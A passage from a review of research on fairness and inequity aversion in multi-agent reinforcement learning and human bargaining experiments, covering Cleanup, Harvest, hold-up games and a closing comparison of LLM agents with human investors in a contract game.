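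McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode, so no agent could rely on having the same partners. They used Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with apples in separate patches, where a patch dies when an agent eats its last apple. In some populations all agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around a mean. Equality ranges from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all agents get the same amount.

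| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° (equal rewards) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

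McKee and colleagues did not train the original inequity-averse agents for comparison, but they describe the 45° agents as similar. The 45° agents earned almost nothing in Cleanup, possibly because the angle in the formula depends on the ratio of rewards and not on their size. In the two-party project, the angle is 45° whether both parties invest 1 or both invest 10, so a 45° target gives them no additional reason to invest. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the 45° agents, because McKee and colleagues chose *w* by testing altruistic populations.

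The altruistic agents earned much more, but their earnings were very unequal. Each agent aims for the others to receive everything, which they cannot all achieve at once. Most agents did the work that benefits the group, while a few specialised in eating the apples.

The mixed populations with a mean target of 75° did best in Cleanup, and McKee and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of targets. However, they did not train a population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the higher return could come from a better target instead. Among the mixed populations in Cleanup, a wider spread of targets did not significantly raise the median agent's return when the mean was high. In HarvestPatch they found a small effect. The mean target seems to matter more than the spread.

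The behaviour of individual agents is consistent with this interpretation. In one successful Cleanup population with a mean target of 75°, agents with higher targets removed more pollution and tended to leave for the river while apples were still in view. This kept the orchard growing, whereas selfish agents have no reason to leave until the apples run out.

A fixed target can also discourage useful work. An agent with a high target incurs a penalty for eating an apple that nobody else would have eaten, if eating it moves the division further from the agent's target. Unequal agents create another problem, and Demir and colleagues correct both the fixed-target objective and inequity aversion to address it.

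### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei and colleagues combined a concern for others' rewards with a preference for equality, in a paper in 2022 conference format that they posted as a preprint in July 2026. For two agents, their utility is

$$u_i = \bigl[s\,R_i^{\rho} + (1-s)\,R_j^{\rho}\bigr]^{1/\rho},$$

where *s* is the weight on the agent's own return and *ρ* controls fairness. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution function. If *ρ* is 1, it is the same as reward exchange, and equality does not matter. As *ρ* falls, a gain to the poorer agent counts for more, and at minus infinity only the poorer agent's return matters. Wei and colleagues describe a *ρ* of 0 as indifference to inequality, but the formula gives that result only when *ρ* is 1.

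Each *R* is a return, the discounted sum of rewards from the current step onwards, whereas the original inequity-averse agents compare what everyone has already earned. Training therefore counts the apples a cleaner will be able to eat later. The agents still need to know everyone's rewards.

For Cleanup, Wei and colleagues set *s* to 0.3 and *ρ* to 0.2. With these values, party A's utility in the two-party project would be:

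| | B invests 10 | B invests 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests 10** | 100 | 39.8 |
| **A invests 1** | 6.8 | 10 |

Of these two choices, A does better by investing 10 whatever B does, whereas an inequity-averse A would match an investment of 1. Altruism is enough to produce this difference. With a *ρ* of 1, which removes the preference for equality, A's utility would be 76.6 if it invested alone and 33.4 if it let B invest alone, so it would still invest 10 in both cases.

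The results in two-agent Cleanup, with a cleaning beam that failed half the time, were much better than those for group reward.

| Cleanup, two agents | Group average | Altruism and fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Group reward per step | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Cleaning actions per step | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Equality of rewards | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Equality of cleaning | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Runs in which both agents cleaned | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

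The new agents earned more than twice as much as the selfish and inequity-averse pairs. They cleaned only slightly more than the pairs trained on group reward, but each cleaning action led to over 60 per cent more apples. Sharing the work was therefore more productive as well as more equal. The unreliable beam may have increased this advantage, because a single cleaner struggles to keep up when half its attempts fail. When the beam always worked, both new agents cleaned in six runs out of ten, compared with three for inequity aversion and none for group reward.

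In Harvest, the new agents earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 under group reward. Each method had only one training run in this game, so the gap is less certain than the one in Cleanup. Wei and colleagues also chose *s* and *ρ* separately for each game. They acknowledge that rewards unrelated to an agent's own actions add noise and slow its learning. Another limitation is that the agents tend not to punish free-riders.

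### Estimating other agents' rewards

The objectives described so far all require an agent to know its partners' rewards, which a simulation can supply but most real settings cannot. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, have each agent estimate them from its own experience:

1. The agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next.
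2. It applies the same model to a partner's observations and actions. If eating an apple gave the agent 1 point, the model will also assign about 1 point to a partner that eats an apple.
3. It adds up these estimates over time and uses them in place of the partner's true rewards.

If $f_i$ is agent *i*'s reward model, its estimate of *j*'s reward is

$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(\text{before}_j,\ \text{action}_j,\ \text{after}_j),$$

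where "before" and "after" stand for what *j* observed before and after its action. During training, the agent still needs to see its partners' observations and actions. The estimate also matches a partner's true reward only if the same events are worth the same to both.

Mohamed and colleagues used these estimates in several social preferences. One is inequity aversion, with the same formula as before. Another, which we can call benevolence, adds a multiple of the others' average running sum to the agent's own reward. For benevolence, they got better results overall when they used the estimates to decide how strongly to reinforce each action instead of to change the reward.

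For inequity aversion, they also added a look-ahead, the agent's estimate of the reward that will follow from its partner's position. A running sum makes an agent that has just cleaned the river look poor, even though it may soon have apples to eat. With a strong guilt penalty, other agents then stop eating to avoid being ahead. The look-ahead reduces the apparent gap by counting the cleaner's expected apples.

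The table shows results for five agents in Cleanup. Each value is an average over eight training runs that were not used to choose the settings.

| Agents | Group return | Return of the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards | 1,286 | 83 |

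Benevolent agents with true rewards produced the most, but the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. In the inequity-averse group with estimated rewards, the two poorest did about half, close to the equal share of 40 per cent. That group's return was only 12 per cent below the highest.

Mohamed and colleagues report that the look-ahead doubled the return of the inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards. Without it, these agents would have earned about 680, less than the 964 earned by agents that saw true rewards but had no look-ahead. The improvement therefore comes from considering future rewards, as in the utility of Wei and colleagues, rather than from being unable to see other agents' rewards.

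The look-ahead can also fail when agents have a limited view. In these experiments every agent could see the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted the view to 15 by 15 squares, the inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and a look-ahead earned nothing. Their reward estimates were still accurate, but they misjudged the value of positions from which they could see only part of the map. Agents with true rewards also earned nothing with the look-ahead, compared with 573 without it. Benevolent agents with estimated rewards still earned about 1,280.

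Mohamed and colleagues also used a game called Escape Room. In the five-agent version, three agents must each give up 1 point to hold a lever so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each, for a maximum group return of 17. Selfish agents never learn to hold the lever. Inequity-averse agents reached 17 with both true and estimated rewards, but the same three agents gave up a point in every episode.

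To spread this loss, Mohamed and colleagues gave agents a record of average returns over many episodes and reduced the value of further gains to agents that had been ahead. The group return fell to about 13, but the worst-off agent gained 1.3 points per episode instead of losing 1. But the agents held the lever about as often as if each had chosen independently at random, rather than learning to take turns in a fixed order, so sometimes too few or too many held it.

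### Guilt calibrated to human data

Most researchers choose the strength of a fairness penalty by trying several values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to derive it from human data instead. In their dataset, 40 people in a brain scanner chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner too. Mehta and Shah calculated how much participants' reported happiness after a partner's bad result differed depending on whether the participant or the partner had made the choice. They used this difference, 1.118, as the weight *w* on guilt.

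In their game, two agents take turns choosing for both. If the chooser picks the lottery, it trains on

$$r_{\text{chooser}} - w\,\max\{\mathrm{EV} - r_{\text{partner}},\,0\},$$

divided by a constant, where EV is the lottery's expected value. The chooser needs to know its partner's payoff. The penalty depends on how far this falls below the expected value, and not on how much the chooser itself earned, so it represents concern about harming a partner more than a dislike of inequality.

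| Guilt weight *w* | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 1.118 | 0.46 |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 0.48 |

The calibrated agents came closest to people, but this is weak evidence for the calibration. The standard error of the weight is 7.39, so a 95 per cent interval would run from about −13 to 16. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.44) and treat it as a starting value. The calculation also uses only choices and happiness ratings, not the brain scans. Finally, the estimate is in happiness points per bad result, but the penalty applies it to units of payoff, and the two scales may not match.

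The share of safe choices rose with the weight, and 1.118 was the highest of the four weights tested, so a somewhat higher weight might have matched people even better. Mehta and Shah also trained each version only once, so the difference in results between weights of 1 and 1.118 could be due to chance. Their experiment provides little evidence about joint projects because it has no inequity-averse baseline and neither agent can invest to increase what the pair earns.

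### How well has inequity aversion held up?

Later experiments have reproduced the original Cleanup result for some group sizes but not others. Mohamed and colleagues, using a different learning algorithm, found that inequity-averse agents with true rewards earned almost four times as much as selfish ones in groups of five, and more than twice as much in groups of three (820 compared with 373). The difference was negligible in groups of seven (345 compared with 313). Wei and colleagues had found little benefit for pairs.

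The Harvest result has fared worse. In groups of seven, inequity-averse agents averaged a return of −1,935, while selfish agents earned 211. An average this low is possible only if the agents fined each other heavily. The 95 per cent interval extends more than 4,500 points in each direction, so a few very bad runs probably account for much of the loss. Hughes and colleagues' envious agents also lost a great deal to fines, but they gained more from their restraint. The later result suggests that fines can easily outweigh those gains.

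Differences in implementation could explain some of the weaker results for inequity aversion. Kim and Sycara's inequity-averse baseline, for example, compares rewards directly, without a running sum, so it may penalise whoever has just eaten an apple. But Mohamed and colleagues kept the running sum, and their benevolent agents with true rewards still produced more than inequity-averse ones in both Cleanup and Harvest.

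### Fairness or concern for others?

Wei and colleagues varied altruism and fairness separately. When they raised the weight on the partner's return in Cleanup, the agents cleaned more. When they held that weight at 0.7 and strengthened the preference for equality, the total amount of cleaning hardly changed, but the agents divided the work and the apples more evenly. In Harvest, altruism prevented overharvesting. An extreme preference for equality partly prevented it, and weaker ones did not help.

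McKee and colleagues found a similar pattern in the populations they trained, where targets well above 45° raised returns far more than a target of equal rewards did. Most of the extra cooperation in these experiments therefore seems to come from concern for others, while fairness mainly affects who does the work and who benefits. Similarly, Faravelli and colleagues found that human subjects invested more than selfish players would, even when this made payoffs less equal.

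The strongest counterexample is the inequity-averse group with a look-ahead in Cleanup. Its agents did not benefit directly from their partners' rewards, yet they produced over five times as much as selfish agents and left nobody poor. A preference for equality can therefore motivate substantial investment if agents accurately estimate and compare what each can expect to earn.

Equal outcomes do not always indicate a preference for fairness, though. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents in Harvest whose own reward was scaled up and which had no information about the other agents. These agents scored higher than every group with a social preference on a measure that favors returns that are both high and even.

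## When does a preference for equality discourage investment?

In the two-party project with equal shares, the parties earn the same whenever they invest the same, so a party that dislikes inequality has a reason to match its partner. This no longer holds when roles, costs or returns are unequal. In the experiment by Faravelli and colleagues, an envious weak player could narrow the earnings gap only by investing less. Even a selfish party can be discouraged from investing if it expects a partner who prefers equality to refuse an unequal division.

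### Giving up a fallback

Suppose an investor and a partner have a sum *M* to divide. The investor makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the partner refuses, it gets nothing and the investor gets its outside option *C*, the amount it can earn elsewhere. Investing raises *M* but lowers *C*. For example, a manufacturer that adapts its factory to one customer can make more valuable parts for that customer but finds it harder to sell to anyone else.

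If the investor and the partner are both selfish, there is no hold-up problem. The partner accepts even a tiny share of *M*, so the investor keeps nearly all of it and invests whenever investing makes *M* larger.

Now let the partner have Fehr-Schmidt preferences with envy *α*. If it accepts an offer of *y*, it is behind by *M* − 2*y*. If it refuses, it is still behind by *C*, because the investor has its outside option. It therefore accepts if

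$$y - \alpha(M-2y) \ge -\alpha C, \quad\text{or}\quad y \ge \frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}\,(M-C).$$

*M* − *C* is the surplus, the amount the two gain by agreeing. A better outside option makes the partner less demanding, since refusing does less to bring the investor down to its level. An investor that makes the lowest acceptable offer keeps

$$\frac{(1+\alpha)M + \alpha C}{1+2\alpha}.$$

The outside option thus raises the investor's payoff even though the investor never uses it. If investing raises the sum by Δ*M* and lowers the outside option by Δ*C*, the investor declines when

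$$\frac{\Delta M}{\Delta C} < \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

Suppose the sum is 200, the outside option is 40, and investing would raise the sum to 215 but remove the outside option. If *α* is 1, the investor keeps about 147 without investing and 143 after investing, so it declines and the pair misses out on the extra 15. Any increase in the sum would have been efficient, because the outside option is worth nothing to the pair once they agree.

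| Partner's *α* | Smallest gain in the sum, per point of outside option lost, that makes investing worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 |

The threshold is always below 1, so an investor that knows its partner's *α* will invest if the sum grows by at least as much as the outside option shrinks.

The 60 that the supplier spent on retooling lowered its payoff, so a buyer with enough guilt would compensate for it. A lost outside option, however, does not appear in anyone's payoff after an agreement, so a partner that compares only final payoffs has no loss to compensate for.

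### Not knowing how envious the partner is

An investor usually has to guess its partner's *α*. Let *σ* be the fraction of the surplus that it offers and *p*(*σ*) the probability that the partner accepts. The investor's expected payoff is

$$C + K(M-C), \quad\text{where } K = p(\sigma)(1-\sigma).$$

The best *σ* is the same whether or not the investor has invested, because *p* depends only on how envious partners are. The investor declines if

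$$\frac{\Delta M}{\Delta C} < \frac{1-K}{K}.$$

With Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution of envy, the best offer is a third of the surplus. Ninety per cent of partners accept it, so *K* is 0.6 and the investor turns down any project that adds less than 0.67 to the sum for each point the investor loses from its outside option. If the investor knew that its partner had the average *α* of 0.85, the threshold would be only 0.46. Uncertainty about the partner's *α* raises the threshold because the investor falls back on its outside option if the partner refuses.

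Some investments add exactly as much to the sum as they take from the outside option. An investor that offers 40 per cent of the surplus does better not to make such an investment if it estimates the chance of acceptance at below 5/6, because *K* is then less than one half.

But an investor this pessimistic should make a better offer. Every partner in the model accepts half the surplus, however envious, so the investor can always achieve a *K* of one half. If it makes the best offer, it is at worst indifferent to an investment of this kind. It would prefer not to invest only if it also disliked risk, feared that some partners would refuse even half the surplus, or misjudged its offer.

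### Hold-up in the laboratory

An experiment in Britain used this borderline case. Each of 48 investors could invest, which left 240 tokens to divide and no outside option, or not invest, which left 200 tokens to divide and an outside option of 40. Offers had to be multiples of 20, and 48 partners stated in advance which offers they would accept in each case. If all players were selfish, every investor would invest, offer 20 tokens and keep 220.

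Only 22 of the 48 investors (46 per cent) invested. When the experimenters invited the subjects back to play again about two months later, 19 of the 41 investors who returned (also 46 per cent) invested. Many of those who declined in the original sessions said they preferred a guaranteed 40 tokens. Their caution depends on fairness, because a selfish partner would never refuse a positive offer.

The loss was moderate. If partners had accepted every offer, the average pair would have divided 218 of the 240 available tokens (91 per cent), but refusals reduced the actual total further.

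Investors gained little. On average, they offered 42 per cent of the surplus, or about 100 tokens, while those who kept the outside option offered 43 per cent, or about 69. Roughly three-quarters of the extra 40 tokens therefore went to the partner. Investors also received nothing if the partner refused. With an offer of 40 per cent and an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, which the experimenters treat as typical, the expected payoff is about 115 with investment and 117 without. One would expect a nearly even split between investing and declining if most people saw little difference between the two.

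### Why partners did not reward investment

A partner who appreciated the investment could have rewarded it by accepting a lower offer, as models based on intentions allow. To test for this, the experimenters had the same subjects divide the same sums in control games, where the investor could not choose the sum or the outside option.

Of the 48 partners, 35 set the same minimum for the 240 tokens whether or not the investor had chosen to create the larger sum, and the average minimum did not differ significantly. Investors apparently expected this, since 17 of the 22 who invested made the same offer as in the corresponding control game.

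Partners may have ignored the investment out of self-serving bias, because acknowledging it would have cost them money. To test this, the experimenters asked 42 other people, who had no stake in the outcome, which offers a fair partner should accept. If self-interest had been the reason, these observers should have set a lower minimum after a voluntary investment, but they did not. Twenty-seven of them gave the same minimum for the 240 tokens in both situations. Only one person's comments mentioned reciprocity, and that person wanted to punish investors who kept the outside option.

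The experimenters concluded that reciprocity was missing from people's idea of fairness in this game, and that partners were not merely excusing themselves. But while partners demanded a roughly constant share of the surplus, observers thought the minimum should be 30 to 32 per cent of the whole sum, regardless of the outside option. If the observers' minimum had determined the division, an investor would have kept about 166 tokens after investing and 138 otherwise, so investing would clearly have been worthwhile even without reciprocity.

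This is limited evidence about reciprocity in general. To keep any reciprocity weak, the experimenters chose an investment that returned only one token for each token of outside option, whereas an investor's contribution triples in the standard trust game. Subjects also played the control games just before the main game, which may have encouraged them to repeat their answers. When they returned two months later and played without the control games, partners demanded less of the 240 tokens than before. This could reflect some reciprocity, although investors also offered less. The observers had no money at stake beyond a prize draw.

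### When learners compare unequal rewards

Inequity aversion can also misdirect learning agents that do not bargain. Most fairness methods treat a difference in rewards as a sign that one agent has cooperated less than another. Demir and colleagues point out that agents with different abilities or rewards can earn different amounts even when they behave the same way.

They illustrate the problem with a prisoner's dilemma in which B's previous conviction adds five years to any sentence B receives. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers, with A's first.

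| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **A defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

B serves the longer sentence in all four outcomes. If both cooperate, the gap is five years. By defecting, B shortens its own sentence by a year and reduces the gap to two years, so an envious B has even more reason to defect. No values of *α* and *β* in the Fehr-Schmidt formula make B cooperate.

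A is ahead even when it cooperates and B defects. If its *β* is above 1/3, guilt makes A cooperate whatever B does. Inequity aversion therefore leads to an outcome in which A cooperates and B defects, and the fairness term still penalizes A for being ahead.

Demir and colleagues rescale each agent's payoffs so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
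| **A cooperates** | 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Mutual cooperation now counts as equal. An agent that defects against a cooperator gains 0.33 but ends up 1 further ahead of its partner, so either agent will cooperate with a cooperating partner if its *β* is above 1/3. If its partner defects, the agent defects too, which protects it from exploitation.

The full method has three parts:

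1. **Comparing agents with their own range.** In a game with many steps, the agents compare running sums of recent rewards, as in the original method, but each sum is first rescaled:

$$\text{rescaled sum} = \frac{\text{current sum} - \text{low}}{\text{high} - \text{low}}.$$

Here "low" and "high" are the lowest and highest values that the agent's own running sum has reached so far.

2. **Different weights for different agents.** Each agent's *α* and *β* are multiplied by a factor that depends on its type. Agents with more influence on the environment can have a higher factor, and so a stronger reason to consider others.
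3. **Local information.** An agent receives the rescaled sums of the agents it can see. For the rest, it relies on the most recent estimate held by any visible agent.

### Corrected learners in Coins and Harvest

Demir and colleagues tested the method in two games, Coins and Harvest. In Coins, each of two agents earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Cooperating means leaving the other agent's coins alone. In Harvest, ten agents can fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps.

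In one version of each game, some agents earn 0.5 for each item and others earn 1.5. The penalties in Coins scale with the rewards, so the high-reward agent loses 3 points when its partner takes its coin, while the low-reward agent loses 1. Other versions keep rewards equal but change what some agents' actions do. In Coins, one agent can take its partner's coin to make only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps. In Harvest, half of the agents have a wider beam.

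Selfish learners took coins indiscriminately and depleted the apples in Harvest. The table compares inequity-averse agents with and without the corrections.

| Game | Comparing raw rewards | With the three corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | some cooperation, especially difficult for the high-reward agent | both agents take only their own coins |
| Coins, unequal effect on new coins | more cooperative than selfish agents | full cooperation much sooner |
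| Harvest, unequal rewards | low-reward agents stop moving and the others take the remaining apples | both types stay active and use the beam less |
| Harvest, unequal beams | better than selfish agents, but a wider gap between the types | the gap disappears and there is less aggression |

Harvest with unequal rewards is the clearest case of fairness discouraging useful activity. Demir and colleagues attribute the low-reward agents' inactivity to an envy penalty, which these agents incurred because they fell behind even when they behaved like the others. When agents instead had a target of equal rewards, based on social value orientation, the low-reward agents aimed their beams at the high-reward ones, since removing a richer agent made rewards more equal.

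Demir and colleagues present these results mainly as learning curves from ten training runs per method. They tested the three corrections together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. The corrected agents also had weights that the researchers chose by hand for each agent type. In the unequal-reward version of Coins, for example, the weight was 12 for the high-reward agent and 4 for the low-reward agent.

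Rescaling also depends on a particular view of fairness. In the corrected prisoner's dilemma, sentences of one year and six years count as equal because each falls at the same point between that prisoner's best and worst outcomes. That seems reasonable if the difference reflects something the agents cannot change. But the method measures an agent's potential by what it has earned so far, so an agent that others have always kept poor will have a low maximum and may appear to be doing as well as its rich partners. The correction can therefore hide a real injustice while removing a misleading reason to defect.

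### Unequal partners in human groups

Demir and colleagues cite several human experiments in which unequal payoffs lowered cooperation. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) found that the effect depends on who has the resources and how contributions turn into returns. They tested more than 1,600 students in Beijing, most of them in pairs that stayed together for 20 rounds or slightly more.

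Each pair had 48 units per round, divided either equally or 36 to 12. In the linear version of the game, each contribution was multiplied by the contributor's productivity, and the two players shared the result equally. Productivity was below 2, so a player always got back less from its own contribution than it put in. The payoffs in the table follow from these rules.

| Endowments | Productivities | Payoff to each if both contribute everything | Player 1's gain over contributing nothing together | Average share contributed |
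|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 24 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 38.4 | 14.4 | about 70% |
| 24 and 24 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 38.4 | 14.4 | about 70% |
| 36 and 12 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 42.0 | 6.0 | about 70% |
| 36 and 12 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 38.4 | 2.4 | between 55% and 70% |
| 36 and 12 | 1.3 and 1.9 | 34.8 | −1.2 | about 55% |

Full contributions are efficient and make payoffs equal in all five cases, even if one player starts with three times as much as the other. But the richer player may gain little from them. When the richer player was also less productive, it would have been better off if neither player contributed.

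Pairs produced the most when the richer player was more productive. They contributed as large a share as equal pairs, and more of it came from the player whose units were worth more. Both players gave everything in 43.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 18.3 per cent when the richer player was less productive.

The Fehr-Schmidt model predicts the same order for richer players. Each unit that a richer player contributes while ahead closes the gap by one point. The player loses 0.05 points per unit if its productivity is 1.9, 0.2 if it is 1.6 and 0.35 if it is 1.3, and it needs a *β* at least as large as this loss to contribute. The average human *β* of about 0.33 is enough in the first two cases but not quite in the third. A poorer player widens the gap by contributing while behind, so under the model it has no reason to contribute first.

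Reciprocity seems to have been that reason. In the linear game, players contributed more after their partner had done so, and Wang and colleagues found that a model with fairness preferences but no reciprocity could not explain the high contributions. Unlike the partners in the British experiment, these players met repeatedly, so rewarding a partner's contribution could also be in their own interest.

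### Disagreeing about what is fair

In another version of the game, each player received 20 units if the pair's contributions reached a threshold, and nothing otherwise. Unequal endowments reduced the pairs' earnings in this version, even when the richer player was more productive.

Suppose the players have 36 and 12 units, are equally productive, and need to contribute 24 units between them. They could split the contribution in several ways that someone might call fair.

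| Rule | Richer player pays | Poorer player pays | Final payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount | 12 | 12 | 44 and 20 |
| Same proportion | 18 | 6 | 38 and 26 |
| Same final payoff | 24 | 0 | 32 and 32 |

Under the last rule, the richer player would end up with less than the 36 it keeps without the project. Both players gain under either of the first two rules, but each does better under a different one. When the players have equal endowments and productivities, the three rules give the same result.

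Wang and colleagues found that pairs with unequal endowments often missed the threshold or contributed too much in the early rounds. The most common outcome was that both players gave half of their endowment (the equal-proportion rule). Groups of four had trouble coordinating throughout the game. People can therefore fail to invest because they disagree about what is fair, even if all of them are willing to contribute what they consider a fair share.

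To model these preferences, Wang and colleagues used a penalty on unequal contributions instead of unequal payoffs:

$$u_i = x_i - k\,\frac{|c_1-c_2|}{\max(e_1,e_2)} - g\left|\frac{c_1}{e_1}-\frac{c_2}{e_2}\right|,$$

where $x_i$ is material payoff, $c$ is a contribution and $e$ an endowment. The weight *k* applies to differences in the amounts contributed, and *g* to differences in the proportions. They simulated players with these preferences who could respond to their partner's last contribution and gradually adopt better strategies.

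For the linear game, the best fit was a *k* of 0 and a *g* of 14, which suggests that players mainly compared proportions. Fitting the threshold game required both weights to be positive, but many combinations fitted about equally well. A single pair of weights for both games fitted less well. The evidence for particular values is weak, since the researchers chose them to match the average surplus in only five treatments per game. Still, the importance of proportions supports the idea behind Demir and colleagues' correction, that people judge cooperation partly by what each participant can do.

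### Equalising through contracts

The agents that do the work do not need to prefer equality for their payoffs to be equal. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) had a separate learner, the principal, set the terms for two selfish agents of unequal ability.

The agents collect coins on a small grid. Each agent earns 1 point for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for the other colour, multiplied by its ability, which the principal cannot observe. An earlier preprint with the same title (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) gives these abilities as 1.25 and 0.75. At every step the principal offers both agents the same share of what they collect and keeps the rest. Acting slightly reduces an agent's reward, and an agent can refuse the offer and stay still.

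A principal that cares only about its own earnings faces a version of the hold-up problem. If it keeps too much, the agents have no reason to collect coins. To prevent this, Tłuczek and colleagues add a penalty for inequality to the principal's reward:

$$\text{principal's earnings} - \lambda \times \text{variance of everyone's wealth}.$$

The penalty covers everyone, including the principal. If it covered only the two agents, it would be zero when both had nothing. Because the principal's wealth also counts, the principal can reduce the penalty only by letting the agents earn about as much as it does.

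The table shows results from the 2026 version, with equality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Total wealth | Equality | Wealth of the poorest party |
|---|---|---|---|
| No principal | 44.6 | 0.95 | 18.0 |
| Selfish principal | 3.4 | 0.20 | −0.2 |
| Fixed share | 45.5 | 0.95 | 11.2 |
| Principal rewarded for the agents' total | 43.0 | 0.85 | 6.9 |
| Principal penalised for inequality | 45.5 | 0.99 | 14.7 |

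The table gives the weight on the agents' total (the sum of what they collect) that produced the most wealth. With the largest weight tested, total wealth fell to 21.2. Changing the weight on the inequality penalty had less effect, with total wealth between 44.6 and 45.5 for the three weights tested.

The penalty prevented the collapse in production that a selfish principal caused, but a fixed share of two-thirds achieved the same total, and the agents collected almost as much with no principal. The weaker agent was also better off without a principal, because it did not have to share its earnings with one. In this game, fair contracts therefore mainly limit the harm a principal can do.

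Unlike Demir and colleagues, Tłuczek and colleagues aim for equal wealth despite unequal ability, and acknowledge that this ignores differences in effort and skill. The goal did not discourage production here, probably because the agents' rewards had no fairness term. The agents could not increase their reward by harming a richer partner or standing still, and the principal could reduce inequality by changing the share it offered. The share was the same for both agents at any moment, but it could vary with the positions on the grid, which may have let the principal favour the weaker agent.

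## Do language-model agents invest as people do?

Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up human ideas of fairness. If so, an agent built on one might invest in a joint project, or repay a partner's investment, where a selfish agent would not. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave two recent models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a hold-up game that economists had already run with people, which allows a direct comparison.

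The human experiment, reported in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011), had 960 participants. It tested whether a contract signed in advance encourages investment even if the parties can renegotiate it later.

### One game, several contracts

A seller can adapt a product for one buyer at a cost of 8. The product is worth 22 to the buyer if the seller adapts it and 10 if not, so adapting it creates a surplus of 4. It is worth nothing to anyone else. The amounts were in euros for the people and in thousands of dollars for the agents. The buyer can see whether the seller adapted the product, but no court can verify it, so a contract cannot make the price depend on it.

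Both parties first decide whether to take part or, if there is a contract, whether to sign it. If either declines, both earn nothing. What happens after the seller's decision depends on the contract:

- **No contract.** The buyer names a price, and the seller accepts or refuses. A selfish buyer offers next to nothing for either version of the product, so a selfish seller does not adapt.
- **Fixed price.** The sale goes ahead at 15 in any case. Adapting would cut the seller's profit from 15 to 7, so a selfish seller does not adapt. The buyer would then pay 15 for something worth 10, and refuses to sign.
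- **Binding option.** The buyer may buy at 15, and otherwise no sale can ever take place. Buying gains the buyer 7 if the seller has adapted the product and loses it 5 if not. The seller earns 7 by adapting and nothing otherwise, so it adapts.
- **Renegotiable option.** The buyer may buy at 15 or let the option lapse and offer its own price. A selfish buyer lets it lapse and offers next to nothing, which leaves the seller no better protected than without a contract.

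Yao and colleagues added a version with no contract, where the rules mention 15 as a commonly quoted but non-binding price. The table shows the share of pairs in which both parties took part and the seller adapted the product.

| Contract | Prediction for selfish parties | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no investment | 41.5% (22 of 53) | 0% |
| None, with a reference price | no investment | not run | 0% |
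| Fixed price | no investment | 23.4% (15 of 64) | 0% |
| Renegotiable option | no investment | 67.2% (43 of 64) | 0% |
| Binding option | investment | 90.9% (50 of 55) | 100% |

The agents played 288 games under each contract, with Opus selling to Sol, Sol selling to Opus, and Sol selling to itself. In all three pairings, the sellers invested more reliably than people did under the binding option, where investing is profitable for a selfish seller, and never invested under the other contracts.

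The clearest sign of fairness among the people comes from the fixed price. The seller was paid 15 whether or not it adapted, yet in nearly a quarter of pairs the seller gave up 8 to raise the buyer's payoff by 12. Adapting changes the payoffs from 15 for the seller and −5 for the buyer to 7 each, so the Fehr-Schmidt model predicts it for any seller with a *β* above 0.4. A concern for total welfare would explain it equally well. Every agent buyer refused to sign at 15, so the agent sellers never faced this choice. In a later test with lower fixed prices, agent buyers signed all 96 contracts and no seller adapted.

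### Why inequity aversion does not explain the effect of the option

People invested much more often with a renegotiable option contract than with no contract. According to Yao and colleagues, Hoppe and Schmitz argue that standard models of social preferences predict no difference, because the buyer can set the price in both cases.

In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a buyer with a *β* above 0.5 pays 15 once the seller has adapted the product, because that price leaves each party with 7. The buyer can do this by using the option if there is a contract, or by offering 15 if there isn't. A selfish buyer offers the least that it thinks the seller will accept, with or without a contract. The option doesn't let the buyer reach any new outcome, so a model in which only final payoffs matter predicts the same prices and investment in both cases.

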